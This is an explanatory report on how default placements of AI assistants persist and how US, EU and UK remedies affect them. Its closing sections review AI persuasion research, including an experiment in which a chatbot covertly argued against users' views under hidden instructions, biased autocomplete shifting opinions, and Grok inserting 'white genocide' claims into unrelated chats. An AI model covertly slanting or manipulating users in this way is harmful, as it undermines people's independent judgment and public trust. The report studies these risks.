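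These cases don't establish how often default positions fail. Two of the five products in the table, Cortana and Bixby, lost their place within nine years. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 5% to 85%. They are far from random, because dramatic cases are more likely to be remembered. Internet Explorer's rise and fall are well known, but nobody has written the history of the preset weather app, which may have kept its users for fifteen years. Google's place in Safari and Teams' place in the office suite haven't ended, so their final length is unknown.

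### What keeps people with a chatbot

ChatGPT has no default position to protect it, but it has other advantages, including users' habits and its name. Many people say "ChatGPT" when they mean any chatbot, much as "Netscape" once meant the web. Netscape's history suggests that a famous name offers little protection once a comparable free product comes with the device. But Netscape also faced restrictions on its distribution, whereas anyone with a browser can reach ChatGPT.

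Subscriptions discourage switching less than they might seem to. Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT may not want to pay another $20 for Claude, but can cancel one before starting the other. Shared workspaces make switching harder. If forty colleagues keep their projects, instructions and custom versions of ChatGPT in one place, moving involves the whole team, as it does with Microsoft Teams.

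Memory is the newest feature that ties users to an assistant. ChatGPT can keep short notes about a user, such as "vegetarian, two children", and since April 2025 it has also been able to draw on past conversations. The software adds relevant material to a request before the model answers it. This material is ordinary text, so another company's model could use it just as well as OpenAI's.

A ChatGPT user can fairly easily export past conversations by asking OpenAI for a copy. Most of the export will be useless to a new assistant, which would have to search years of conversations for the few facts that matter. A quicker way is to ask ChatGPT to list the facts it has stored about the user and paste the list into the new assistant. Anthropic built a memory import for Claude around this method in October 2025.

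A summary loses detail, and neither method moves connected accounts, scheduled tasks or shared projects. EU data protection law gives people a right to a portable copy of the data they provided to a company. According to regulators' guidance, this right doesn't cover what the company inferred about them, which might include some of the most useful notes.

Whether ChatGPT's memory now makes switching harder than a phone's preset does depends on how people use them. Suppose ten of the requests a woman sends ChatGPT each week rely on background that would take her a minute each to retype. If she switched to another assistant, she would at first spend an extra ten minutes a week retyping it. Importing a summary that covers four-fifths of the background would cut this to two minutes, and the time would keep falling as the new assistant learned about her. Suppose she also makes twenty quick requests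 a week with her phone's side button, and opening another app would take three seconds longer each time. Avoiding the preset would take her an extra minute a week for as long as she owns the phone.

On those numbers, memory is the stronger tie, though by much less once she can import it. Someone who asks an assistant two questions a week has hardly any saved memory to lose. The preset probably matters more for that person, mostly because, as in search, people don't think about it.

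The information that assistants store about their users hasn't stopped people from using other assistants. ChatGPT lost much of its share of US prompts in the first half of 2026, when it had more stored about its users than ever. In a poll that accompanied *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026), 59% of 531 voters said they had left ChatGPT for another AI assistant, and 26% said they were staying. The voters were readers of a site for Android enthusiasts, so the poll shows that people can leave, but not that leaving is common.

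Phone makers can also give their assistants context about a user without any earlier chats. Gemini can search a user's Gmail, and Siri AI can draw on what is already on the iPhone. Pasting a summary of old chats into a rival assistant takes a minute, but it doesn't give that assistant continuing access to messages and calendars. If assistants come to depend more on such access than on remembered conversations, the advantage will move back towards whoever controls the device.

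### AI browsers, agents and app directories

Chrome overtook Internet Explorer by giving people another way onto the web on computers whose software Microsoft controlled. AI companies have tried the same approach with their own browsers. Perplexity released Comet in July 2025 and OpenAI released Atlas for the Mac that October, each showing the company's own assistant beside the web page.

Microsoft and Apple would struggle to block a rival browser on PCs and Macs, where people are used to installing what they like and regulators would object. Apple has more control on iPhones, since in most countries it requires every browser to use Apple's engine. Companies can copy a rival browser more easily than they can block it, and Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge already give people an AI browser without switching. Chrome faced a weaker competitor than new AI browsers do, because Microsoft had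 neglected Internet Explorer for years.

Agents that operate apps themselves could make a phone's icons and menus less important. Someone who can say "order the same groceries as last week" doesn't need to find the shop's app. Whether the platform owner can stop a rival's agent depends on where the agent runs:

- On an iPhone, Apple doesn't let one app press the buttons in another, so an outside agent can act only through connections that Apple or the app's developer provides.
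- Android has an accessibility permission, meant for people with disabilities, that lets an app control others. Google decides which apps in its store may use it.
- On a PC, an agent can usually control the mouse and keyboard if the user agrees.
- An agent on its maker's own servers can open websites there, out of reach of the phone's restrictions. The user then has to trust it with logins, and the websites may object. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the shopping agent in Comet.

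Apple and Google are already copying the idea. For example, Siri AI puts together grocery baskets at Blinkit. Agents may well threaten shops and app makers more than phone makers. If people stop opening individual apps, the button that starts the agent becomes more valuable, and on most phones that button starts the default assistant.

An app directory inside a chatbot would let people reach other companies' services without going back to the home screen. OpenAI began letting outside companies, including Spotify and Booking.com, offer apps within ChatGPT in October 2025. WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, has hosted other companies' services since 2017 through "mini programs", which people use to order food, pay bills and book taxis.

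Apple reviews the apps in its store and could have banned WeChat's mini programs, but many Chinese customers would sooner have given up the iPhone than WeChat. ChatGPT's popularity may give OpenAI some of the same protection. But Apple and Google can easily copy an app directory because they already have app stores and relationships with developers. OpenAI also has to persuade people to start in ChatGPT, which WeChat didn't have to do because its users' friends were already there.

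### OpenAI's own devices

OpenAI could also avoid other companies' entry points by selling its own hardware. In July 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was working on a "family of devices" that was "coming soon" (Gangwar, 2026, *Not just one*). The first is reportedly a portable household speaker without a screen. Bloomberg described it as having a camera, a battery and parts that move by themselves (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*). Horne reported in July that OpenAI planned to show it in 2026 and sell it in 2027, though the dates could change.

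A speaker would give OpenAI an entry point in the home, where Amazon and Google already have one, but people would still carry another company's phone. OpenAI is reportedly working on a phone as well. Chinese reports in November said that a Foxconn subsidiary had won the order to assemble it and that it might go on sale in late 2027 or 2028 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer*). Neither company has confirmed this. Qualcomm's chief executive says that some AI firms have started work on phones (Shaik, 2026, *AI firms planning to launch phones to rival Apple, Samsung, and others*).

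Apple is suing OpenAI over trade secrets, alleging that OpenAI obtained confidential information about products, manufacturing and suppliers through former Apple employees. OpenAI disputes this. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, reported that OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices. That could delay OpenAI's hardware, but OpenAI can still design devices without Apple's information, and Apple can't stop another company from making a phone just because it competes with the iPhone.

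The choice of operating system may matter more than the lawsuit, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to know what it will be. If OpenAI used a version of Android, it could control the buttons and the assistant but would probably still want Google's Play Store. In the search case, the court found that Google had licensed the store for free to phone makers that preloaded Chrome and Google Search and put Google's search box on the home screen. Phone makers could add rival browsers and search boxes, but only Samsung did. The court has since restricted such terms, though an OpenAI phone would still depend on Google for its apps. If OpenAI built its own operating system, it would control every entry point but would have to persuade developers to write apps for it, which Microsoft failed to do with its phones.

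The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo has estimated that OpenAI could ship 30 million phones across 2027 and 2028 if development goes smoothly. Kuo expected mass production to start as early as the first half of 2027, so the later launch date in the November reports makes that total less likely. Phone makers sell more than a billion smartphones a year, so 30 million over two years would be little more than 1% of sales. Even if OpenAI sold them all, most people would still use ChatGPT on another company's phone.

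## What courts and regulators have changed

An AI company that doesn't make phones can put its assistant behind a phone's side button only if the company controlling the button agrees or is legally required to allow it. Since late 2025, a US court has limited the deals Google can make for such placements. Britain's CMA has gained powers over Google's and Apple's phone software, and the European Commission has started to define what Android must offer competing assistants.

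### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | What it changes | Why the default may survive anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exclusivity | A device maker can also carry and promote competitors | Many device makers don't want two apps that do the same job |
| Short contracts | Competitors can bid more often | The same company may win every time |
| Payment ban | The default's owner can't share its revenue with the device maker | The device maker may keep the product for nothing because customers like it |
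| Choice screen | The user picks the default | Most people may pick the name they already use |
| Interoperability | A competitor's assistant can use the same buttons, data and functions as the preset one | The user still has to install and select it |
| Data sharing | Competitors can use the leader's data to improve their products | A better product still needs a way to reach people |
| Separation | A different company owns the entry point | The new owner can sell the place or fill it with its own product |

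Exclusivity bans, payment bans and limits on contract length all regulate deals between two companies. They can't affect Gemini's placement on a Pixel phone, because Google owns both the phone's software and the assistant and doesn't need a deal with another company.

### The judgment of 5 December 2025

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) in the search case took effect in early February 2026, 60 days after Judge Mehta signed it, and runs for six years. For devices sold in the United States, Google may not:

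- refuse a phone maker the Play Store or any other Google app unless it also takes Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or Gemini
- pay a phone maker or wireless carrier, or license apps to it, on condition that it keeps out a competing search engine, browser or AI product
- make its payment for one placement depend on getting another, on the same device or a different one
- sign a distribution contract for any of these products that lasts more than a year

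The third rule is broad because the judgment treats every phone as a separate device, even two of the same model. Samsung could set the side button to open Gemini on half of its phones and Perplexity on the rest, and Google couldn't withhold payment for the Gemini phones because the others use Perplexity. Apple gets the same freedom for Safari, Siri and Spotlight (the iPhone's built-in search). Its contracts with Google must also expressly allow Apple to promote competing search engines and AI products.

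Google may still pay to be the default. If Samsung wants Gemini on every phone it sells, Google can pay it for each one. Google can also ship Search, Google Assistant and Gemini in one software package, provided the phone maker can disable whatever it hasn't licensed. Laptops that run Google's ChromeOS are exempt because Chrome is part of their operating system.

Judge Mehta rejected the government's requests to make Google sell Chrome, to require choice screens and to stop Google favouring its own products. So Google can still make its search engine the default in Chrome.

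Google contested the one-year limit, asking for longer contracts that its partners could leave each year without a fee. The government expected Google to make leaving expensive, for example by raising its payments for every year a partner stayed. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the court chose a fixed end date because Google's partners had renewed earlier contracts "without genuine consideration of an alternative". Competitors now know when each contract ends and can prepare an offer, though the rule does not increase the amount they can offer.

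The judgment also requires Google to help competitors. Qualifying companies, including AI companies, can get parts of Google's search index and some of its data on users' searches at cost. They can also show Google's results for up to 40% of their US queries in the first year. That share then falls over five years to encourage them to build their own search systems. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, testified that the search results "would be helpful now" and that the data would help OpenAI build its own index, according to slides the US Department of Justice used in court. Google doesn't have to disclose its ranking algorithms or its trained language models.

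A committee of five experts with access to Google's source code monitors compliance with the remedies order. Google has told the trial court that the government is demanding measures beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### Why a search case covers Gemini

The government sued Google in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. AI chatbots hardly featured in the 2023 trial, but they were central to the 2025 hearing on remedies. The court found that a chatbot that searches the web does much the same job as a search engine, and it wanted to stop Google from using its dominance in search to win the chatbot market as well.

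Google accepted some rules on AI but wanted looser ones. Under its proposal, it couldn't have required phone makers to take Gemini in order to license the Play Store, but it could have required this for Google Maps. Google argued that it had no market power in AI assistants and that Microsoft attached similar conditions to Copilot. The court replied that it had no evidence of this apart from a statement by Google's lawyer. It added that the remedy was meant to help others compete, so Google had no right to the same freedom as Microsoft.

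The government wanted the judgment to cover any Google product that uses generative AI. The court thought this far too broad and limited the judgment to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics. This covers the Gemini app but not AI features in Gmail, Drive and Photos that do other jobs. The judgment therefore does little about Google's bundling of Gemini with Workspace, which also isn't a deal with a device maker.

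The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Google in the appeal, objects that the judgment covers AI markets that the court never tried. The government's best answer is the Microsoft case, in which a court in 2002 ordered Microsoft to disclose technical information to makers of server software. Withholding that information had played no part in the finding against Microsoft, but the appeals court approved the order. Google says the cases differ because the products in the Microsoft case could help competing operating systems, whereas chatbots don't help competing search engines. But a chatbot can send its users' questions to a search engine, as Copilot can with Bing.

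Google has a weaker case against the contract rules because it had itself proposed applying some of them to AI. Its appeal focuses on a narrower point, that AI companies should not receive its search data and results. Even if Google wins on that point, it could still be barred from tying Gemini to the Play Store.

### Google's appeal

Google's *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026), filed in May, asks the appeals court to reverse the whole case. Google says it already handled 80% of US searches in 2009, before any of the conduct at issue, and that Apple and Mozilla remained free to promote its competitors. It also says there is no evidence that either company would have chosen another search engine without the contracts. Google argues that the trial court was wrong to ask whether the contracts seemed capable of helping Google keep its monopoly, because a better product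 or price can do that too, and the law encourages both.

The government answers that even a company with the best product cannot legally use contracts to shut competitors out of the best way to reach users. If Google wins on this issue, the judgment is overturned, including its rules on Gemini.

Google also argues that the remedies must match the harm its contracts caused, and that the court never made the findings needed to justify forcing it to share its data and results. This argument could succeed even if the monopoly finding stands, in which case Google would lose exclusivity but would not have to share its data.

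### The government's case for a payment ban

The US Department of Justice has also appealed, because the judgment lets Google keep paying for defaults. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (final version, 21 October 2026), it asks for another chance to obtain a ban on search-related payments. Judge Mehta had accepted that a ban could help restore competition and that, without one, device makers would have reason to stay with Google because it can pay more. He refused to impose one mainly because it could hurt the companies that receive the payments.

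Those companies have a lot to lose. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in 2025 that about 85% of Firefox's revenue came from Google. A payment ban meant to increase competition in search could therefore weaken one of the few independent browsers. Mozilla, Apple, Samsung, Motorola and OpenAI have all filed briefs in the appeal. OpenAI would gain if more default placements came up for sale.

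The government says Judge Mehta considered these harms too early. It relies on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont, which had unlawfully acquired shares in General Motors. A lower court had let du Pont keep the shares because selling them would hurt innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court ordered the sale, holding that a court must first find a remedy that restores competition and may weigh hardship only when choosing among several such remedies. On that reading, Mehta had to decide whether his remedies would work without a payment ban, but he expressed only a "hope" that Google wouldn't outbid everyone for AI placements.

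The judge also refused because a study presented to the court predicted that a ban would greatly reduce Google's share but leave users worse off, since most of them prefer Google. Allcott and colleagues' simulation of Bing as the universal default produced a similar result. The government replies that the study left out the long-run benefits of competition. The criticism is fair, but nobody has measured those benefits.

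Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars (2026) propose a compromise called "Pay for Half", under which Google could pay to be the default on only a fraction of devices. To compare this with the present rules, suppose a company makes 100 phones, and being the default on each is worth $12 to Google, $8 to one newcomer and $6 to another. Each phone goes to the highest bidder, who pays just enough to beat the second-highest bid.

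| Rule | Phones that open Google | Phones that open a newcomer | Phone maker's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google may pay for every phone | 100 | 0 | About $800 |
| Google may pay for half | 50 | 50 | About $700 |
| Google may not pay | 0 | 100 | About $600 |

Annual contracts and phone-by-phone bidding don't change the first row, because Google makes the best offer for every phone every year. Under "Pay for Half", a newcomer gets half the phones and the phone maker loses less than it would under a full ban.

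The example assumes that the phone maker always takes the money. If unhappy customers would cost it more than $6 a phone, it would keep Google on all 100 phones under a full ban, and Google would save the $800. Payment bans work best when a competitor is good enough that device makers don't mind presetting it. This condition may be more likely to hold for AI assistants than for search engines.

Judge Mehta declined to consider a partial ban because he had no evidence about one. The government wants a complete ban, but it concedes that if either version would restore competition, the court could choose the one that harms device makers less.

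Some of the government's supporters want stronger remedies. The American Economic Liberties Project asks the appeals court to ban Google's payments for both search and AI placements, and to make Google sell Chrome. The states that sued alongside the federal government argue that without a payment ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

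Google and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to hear the appeal as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, but the hearing was expected in early 2027. Even a complete victory for the government wouldn't stop the payments at once, because the government has asked the appeals court to send the question back to Judge Mehta, who would have to decide it again under the right test.

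### The European Union's rules on assistants

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for large platforms in advance, so the European Commission doesn't have to prove that a particular default harmed competition. The companies it covers must let users change default settings easily and must show a choice screen when people first use certain services.

The law mentions virtual assistants alongside browsers and search engines, but it requires a choice screen only for services the Commission has formally listed. The first list, in September 2023, included no virtual assistants, so Europeans got choice screens for browsers and search engines but not for the assistant opened with a phone's side button.

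The law's interoperability rule may matter more for assistants. It requires Apple and Google to give other companies free access to the phone features that their own services use. An outside assistant might need, for example, to respond to a spoken phrase while the phone is locked or to carry out a task in another app. On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to spell out what the rule means for Android, concentrating on features used by Gemini. In parallel proceedings it took up Google's duty to share search data, including whether makers of AI chatbots are entitled to that data.

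The Commission planned to complete both within six months. It was defining Google's duties and had not accused the company of breaking them. Google said Android was already open and warned that more rules could harm privacy and security.

Apple says it is withholding Siri AI from EU iPhones because the same interoperability rule would give competitors access to private data. The law lets a company take measures to protect the security of its system, but only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. The dispute is therefore largely about how much Apple can demand of an outside assistant before giving it access. A permission screen for each kind of data might be proportionate, but a rule that only Siri may act in other apps probably wouldn't be.

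The law can't make Apple release Siri AI. While Apple withholds it, competitors gain no new access to the iPhone, but Apple also loses the chance to offer its most capable assistant in a market of about 450 million people. Apple held back its first Apple Intelligence features from EU iPhones in 2024, also blaming the DMA, and released them there in spring 2025. The present delay may therefore end too, though Siri AI needs much more access to other apps than those features did.

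### Britain's rules for Google and Apple

The CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search on 10 October 2025, and gave Apple and Google the same status for their mobile platforms on 22 October. Each designation lasts five years. Like the one proposed for Microsoft, it changes little until the CMA adds specific rules.

The search designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. The search rules can therefore apply when the Gemini model answers a question at the top of a results page, but not when the same model answers it in the Gemini app. The CMA excluded the assistant because in 2025 it considered it a different product from search. The two are becoming harder to distinguish as AI Mode becomes more like a chatbot.

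The mobile designations cover Apple's and Google's operating systems, app stores and browsers. A rule about which assistants a phone's button may open would most naturally fall under these designations.

In January 2026 the CMA proposed its first set of rules for Google Search, including fair ranking, more control for publishers over how Google uses their content in AI answers, and choice screens for search on Android phones and in Chrome. In February it proposed to accept commitments from Apple and Google on their app stores, including a promise from Apple to consider developers' requests for access to iPhone features. Commitments are quicker to agree than rules, but they give developers less to rely on if Apple turns them down.

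Japan's new law has gone further on this point, since iPhone owners there can already give the side button to another company's voice app.

### What choice screens have achieved

The best evidence on choice screens comes from Android search. In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (2025), Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo compared changes that regulators forced on Google in Europe, Russia and Turkey. Google's share of mobile searches fell by less than one percentage point in Europe and by more than ten in Russia.

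Europe's choice screen appeared only when people set up a new phone, and at first search engines had to bid for a place on it. Russians with existing phones also saw one, through Chrome. Russia also had Yandex, a search engine that many people already used on their computers, while most Europeans had no comparable alternative to Google. Decarolis and colleagues' comparison therefore can't fully separate the effect of the screen's design from the effect of having a strong competitor. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that the competitor mattered more, because hardly any American Google users switched when researchers made them choose.

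Browser choice screens have helped small companies more visibly. Microsoft accidentally left its European screen out of a version of Windows 7 from May 2011 to July 2012, so about 15 million people didn't see it. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million. Mozilla said that Firefox downloads through the screen had fallen by 63%, to 20,000 a day, and rose to about 50,000 a day once Microsoft restored it. The extra 30,000 a day would come to about 11 million downloads a year in a region of 500 million people, and some of those users presumably never used Firefox much.

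After the DMA's browser choice screens arrived in March 2024, Mozilla reported that daily use of Firefox on iPhones had roughly doubled in Germany and France. Firefox had very few iPhone users before then, so its use could double with little effect on Safari's. Mozilla also has an interest in showing that the screens work, but a rise of that size in both countries is unlikely to be chance.

A choice screen for assistants would probably work more like Russia's search choice screen than Europe's. Many phone owners already know ChatGPT, so it could win a large share of side buttons from the first day, which DuckDuckGo never could in search. But if the screen appeared only on new phones and people replaced their phones every four years, only about a quarter of owners would see it in the first year. Someone who chose ChatGPT might also soon go back to Gemini if ChatGPT couldn't set an alarm or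 read the calendar, so the screen would need interoperability rules too.

A choice screen might also increase concentration. If it sent most people to ChatGPT, it would weaken Google and Apple at the entry point but strengthen the leading chatbot.

### When a company replaces its own model

None of these remedies stops a company from putting a new model inside a product it owns. Google can change the model behind AI Overviews without signing a contract, paying a device maker or asking the user, so rules about contracts and payments do not apply.

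The US judgment's rules cover "successors" of Google Assistant and functionally equivalent successors of the Gemini app, so Google can't avoid them by renaming its assistant. But the rules restrict only the terms on which Google distributes a successor to other companies. Google can still install a far more capable version of Gemini on the phones of people who already have it.

The DMA's choice screens have a similar limit, because the law requires one when a person first uses a listed service, and a new model in the same service doesn't count as a first use. A regulator could require another prompt after a major change, but would have to decide what counts as major. Companies update their models often, and people soon stop reading a question they see every month.

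Interoperability and data sharing work indirectly. If ChatGPT could do everything on an Android phone that Gemini can, an owner who disliked a new Gemini model could switch without losing any features. That would give Google a reason to be careful with replacements that users notice and dislike. It would do much less to discourage changes users don't notice, such as a slight slant in the answers.

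If a court had forced Google to sell Chrome, the buyer would now choose which assistant opens in the browser. The buyer could reject a new Gemini model, but it could also install a worse model, and Chrome's users would have no more say than before.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. This duty applies to Google's next large model whether people use it in Search, through a button or in an app they installed. The duty doesn't give users a right to refuse the new model or keep the old one.

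## Whether default positions would give far more capable AI influence over society

The argument that default positions would give far more capable AI influence over society has four premises:

1. Default positions last for years.
2. Companies replace the models behind them without asking users to choose again.
3. A position with many users gives influence over what those users believe and do.
4. A few companies, and perhaps even fewer models, hold most of these positions.

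If all four hold, a far more capable AI system could inherit broad influence without having to win it.

Evidence from past defaults is mixed on whether default positions last, but Google's removal of Google Assistant leaves little doubt that companies replace assistants without users choosing again. The number of holders of default positions depends on whether one counts buttons, products or models. The premise about influence is the hardest to establish, because a model would have almost no influence if a billion people used it only to set timers.

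### Who has argued something similar

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human work and thought. People would lose that leverage as AI takes over more of both, even if no AI system sought power and AI abilities never jumped suddenly. In their account of culture, people come to rely on "AI intermediaries that curate, interpret, and personalize content", a description that fits default assistants.

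But Kulveit and colleagues describe a process driven by competition, in which firms hand decisions to AI because those that don't will fall behind. The inheritance argument adds a route that needs no decision by the user. It is also narrower, since it concerns one model gaining influence through an existing product, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with humanity losing control of whole systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. Inheritance doesn't depend on that assumption, because it would take only one much better model and a product update.

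*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns of a related risk, that people may come to depend on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. The companies might train the advisers to do this, or might fail to notice that training had skewed them. In Hadshar's invented scenario, citizens ask their personal AI advisers about a merger between two AI companies. Most of the advisers run on those companies' models and argue for the merger.

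Hadshar thinks that interfering with people's understanding probably wouldn't produce extreme concentration of power by itself, though it could contribute. So neither work supports the strongest version of the argument, that holding the default position is enough.

### How well AI persuades people who are paying attention

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. AI moved participants about 13 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters, four of whom were world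 champions, and 4.7 points for ordinary people.

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It answered in under a second with nearly 300 words and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to about 50 words and a minute and a half per reply, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

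This result may apply more to some defaults than to others. A chat panel in Word or the Gemini app can deliver several hundred words at a time, but a spoken answer from Siri is more like the slowed-down AI and usually comes without the six rounds of discussion.

The effects also faded. AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. In the fourth experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Neither detectably affected a new donation about four and a half months later.

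Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them, so reach can matter more than skill. A default position gives an assistant reach, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will give it 14 minutes of attention.

Models still differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Overall, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. A company that changes the model behind its default assistant could therefore make the assistant more persuasive without intending to.

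### When the assistant has to bring up the subject

To be persuaded, people have to receive a message and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue for taking both into account in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In most experiments, people are certain to receive the message because researchers pay them to discuss a chosen subject.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, removed that guarantee. They built a chatbot and had registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks, so that it would become familiar. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three versions of the next eight weeks:

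- a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally
- the same chatbot without those instructions
- the unmodified chatbot, followed by a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale built from three questions, covert argument had a small but probably real effect of 0.05 points out of five, compared with 0.49 for the open conversation.

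The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create openings. The lack of opportunities only partly explains the small effect, because a passing mention in an answer about something else is also a weak form of persuasion. Even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only a fifth of the open conversation's.

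The result was different in a smaller experiment on the same platform, where researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot and instructed it to give some of them a rosy view and others a balanced one. The rosy version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the open conversation, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. A slant seems to shift attitudes much more when the user is already asking about the subject.

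That makes search the more promising place for influence, since people choose what to look up. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, an experiment on ranked-choice voting, found that biased information from an AI-supported search strongly affected attitudes to this little-known policy, though less so among people who had already heard of it. A slanted AI Overview would reach only people who looked the subject up, but at a time when they wanted to learn about it.

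How often people ask about politics also limits assistants' influence. According to figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 5.75% of Claude's US conversations in late September 2026 touched on politics, policy or social issues, and in about 0.01% users asked whom or what to vote for.

### Writing assistants

An assistant can influence people's views just by suggesting words as they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, which changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

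Sterling Williams-Ceci and five colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote a short essay on standardised testing while a model suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of it. Their opinions were nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without suggestions. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

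The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers measured participants' opinions weeks beforehand, so they could see how each person's views changed. They also warned some participants that the suggestions were biased, but the warning made no difference.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. Writers with an AI assistant stop searching their own memory for ideas and start judging and developing the ones it suggests. The paper lists the assistants in Google Docs and Microsoft Word among those that are part of everyday writing.

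The half-point shift is about as large as the effect of Velez and colleagues' open conversation and roughly ten times their covert effect. The scales and participants differ, so the match may be partly coincidence. The writing experiments also measured only short-term changes and had every participant write about the subject in question. An assistant with a slant has no chance to express it in a delivery schedule, but civil servants, journalists and teachers write about public questions at work, often in software their employer chose.

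### Multiplying a small effect by many people

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* suggests that a biased model could sway a whole population if enough people used it. The two main results from Velez and colleagues help explain the appeal of this idea. If a company covertly moved 500 million people by an average of 1 point, and a campaign moved 5 million people by 21 points through open conversations, the company's total effect would be nearly five times as large.

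| | Covert, 500 million people | Open, 5 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 1 point | 21 points |
| Net number of people moved | 5 million | 1.05 million |
| Range from the 95% confidence interval | 8 million the wrong way to 18.5 million the right way | 845,000 to 1.245 million |
| Net number moved if half already agreed | 2.5 million | 525,000 |

On these numbers, the weak influence moves almost five times as many people as the strong one. The third row shows that the experiment leaves this result very uncertain, because a small error in a 1-point estimate becomes millions of people after the multiplication.

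The last row corrects for people who already hold the view being promoted. The experiment had no such conversations, because the chatbot argued against each person's existing view, but a company pushing everybody in one direction would be talking to people who already agreed much of the time.

Both figures describe opinions soon after the persuasion. If the effect of the open conversations faded as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the 1.05 million would shrink to about 155,000 within a year. The covert effect would presumably fade too if the company stopped, but the company can keep persuading people through a default assistant. However, the 1-point estimate comes from people paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, and many owners of a preset assistant use it far less.

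A rival's assistant might lean the opposite way from the default one, and someone who uses both could end up with the views they started with. Friends who discuss what they have read could spread the default assistant's influence or undo it.

The company also has to avoid detection, which gets harder the more users it has. If one user in 100,000 posted evidence of the slant, 5 million users would produce 50 posts and 500 million would produce 5,000. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where users could hardly miss them. The chatbot in the experiment was far subtler, but people still found it slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

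Their actual use didn't measurably fall, although the payments make that result hard to interpret. People who keep a default out of inattention might tolerate such a slant for longer than people who could stop opening an app. A 1-point shift is enough to decide a close election if the company times it right and nobody finds out first.

### Who or what would be doing the influencing

A company might deliberately slant its assistant to sell things or to protect itself. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* imagines an assistant that recommends a hotel chain because its maker is paid for every mention. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if every political campaign could use the best AI, the companies that build it could decide which positions it will argue for. Making an assistant the default extends that influence to people who never compared assistants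 and won't bother to switch. On an iPhone, though, Apple rather than Google would hold most of that power.

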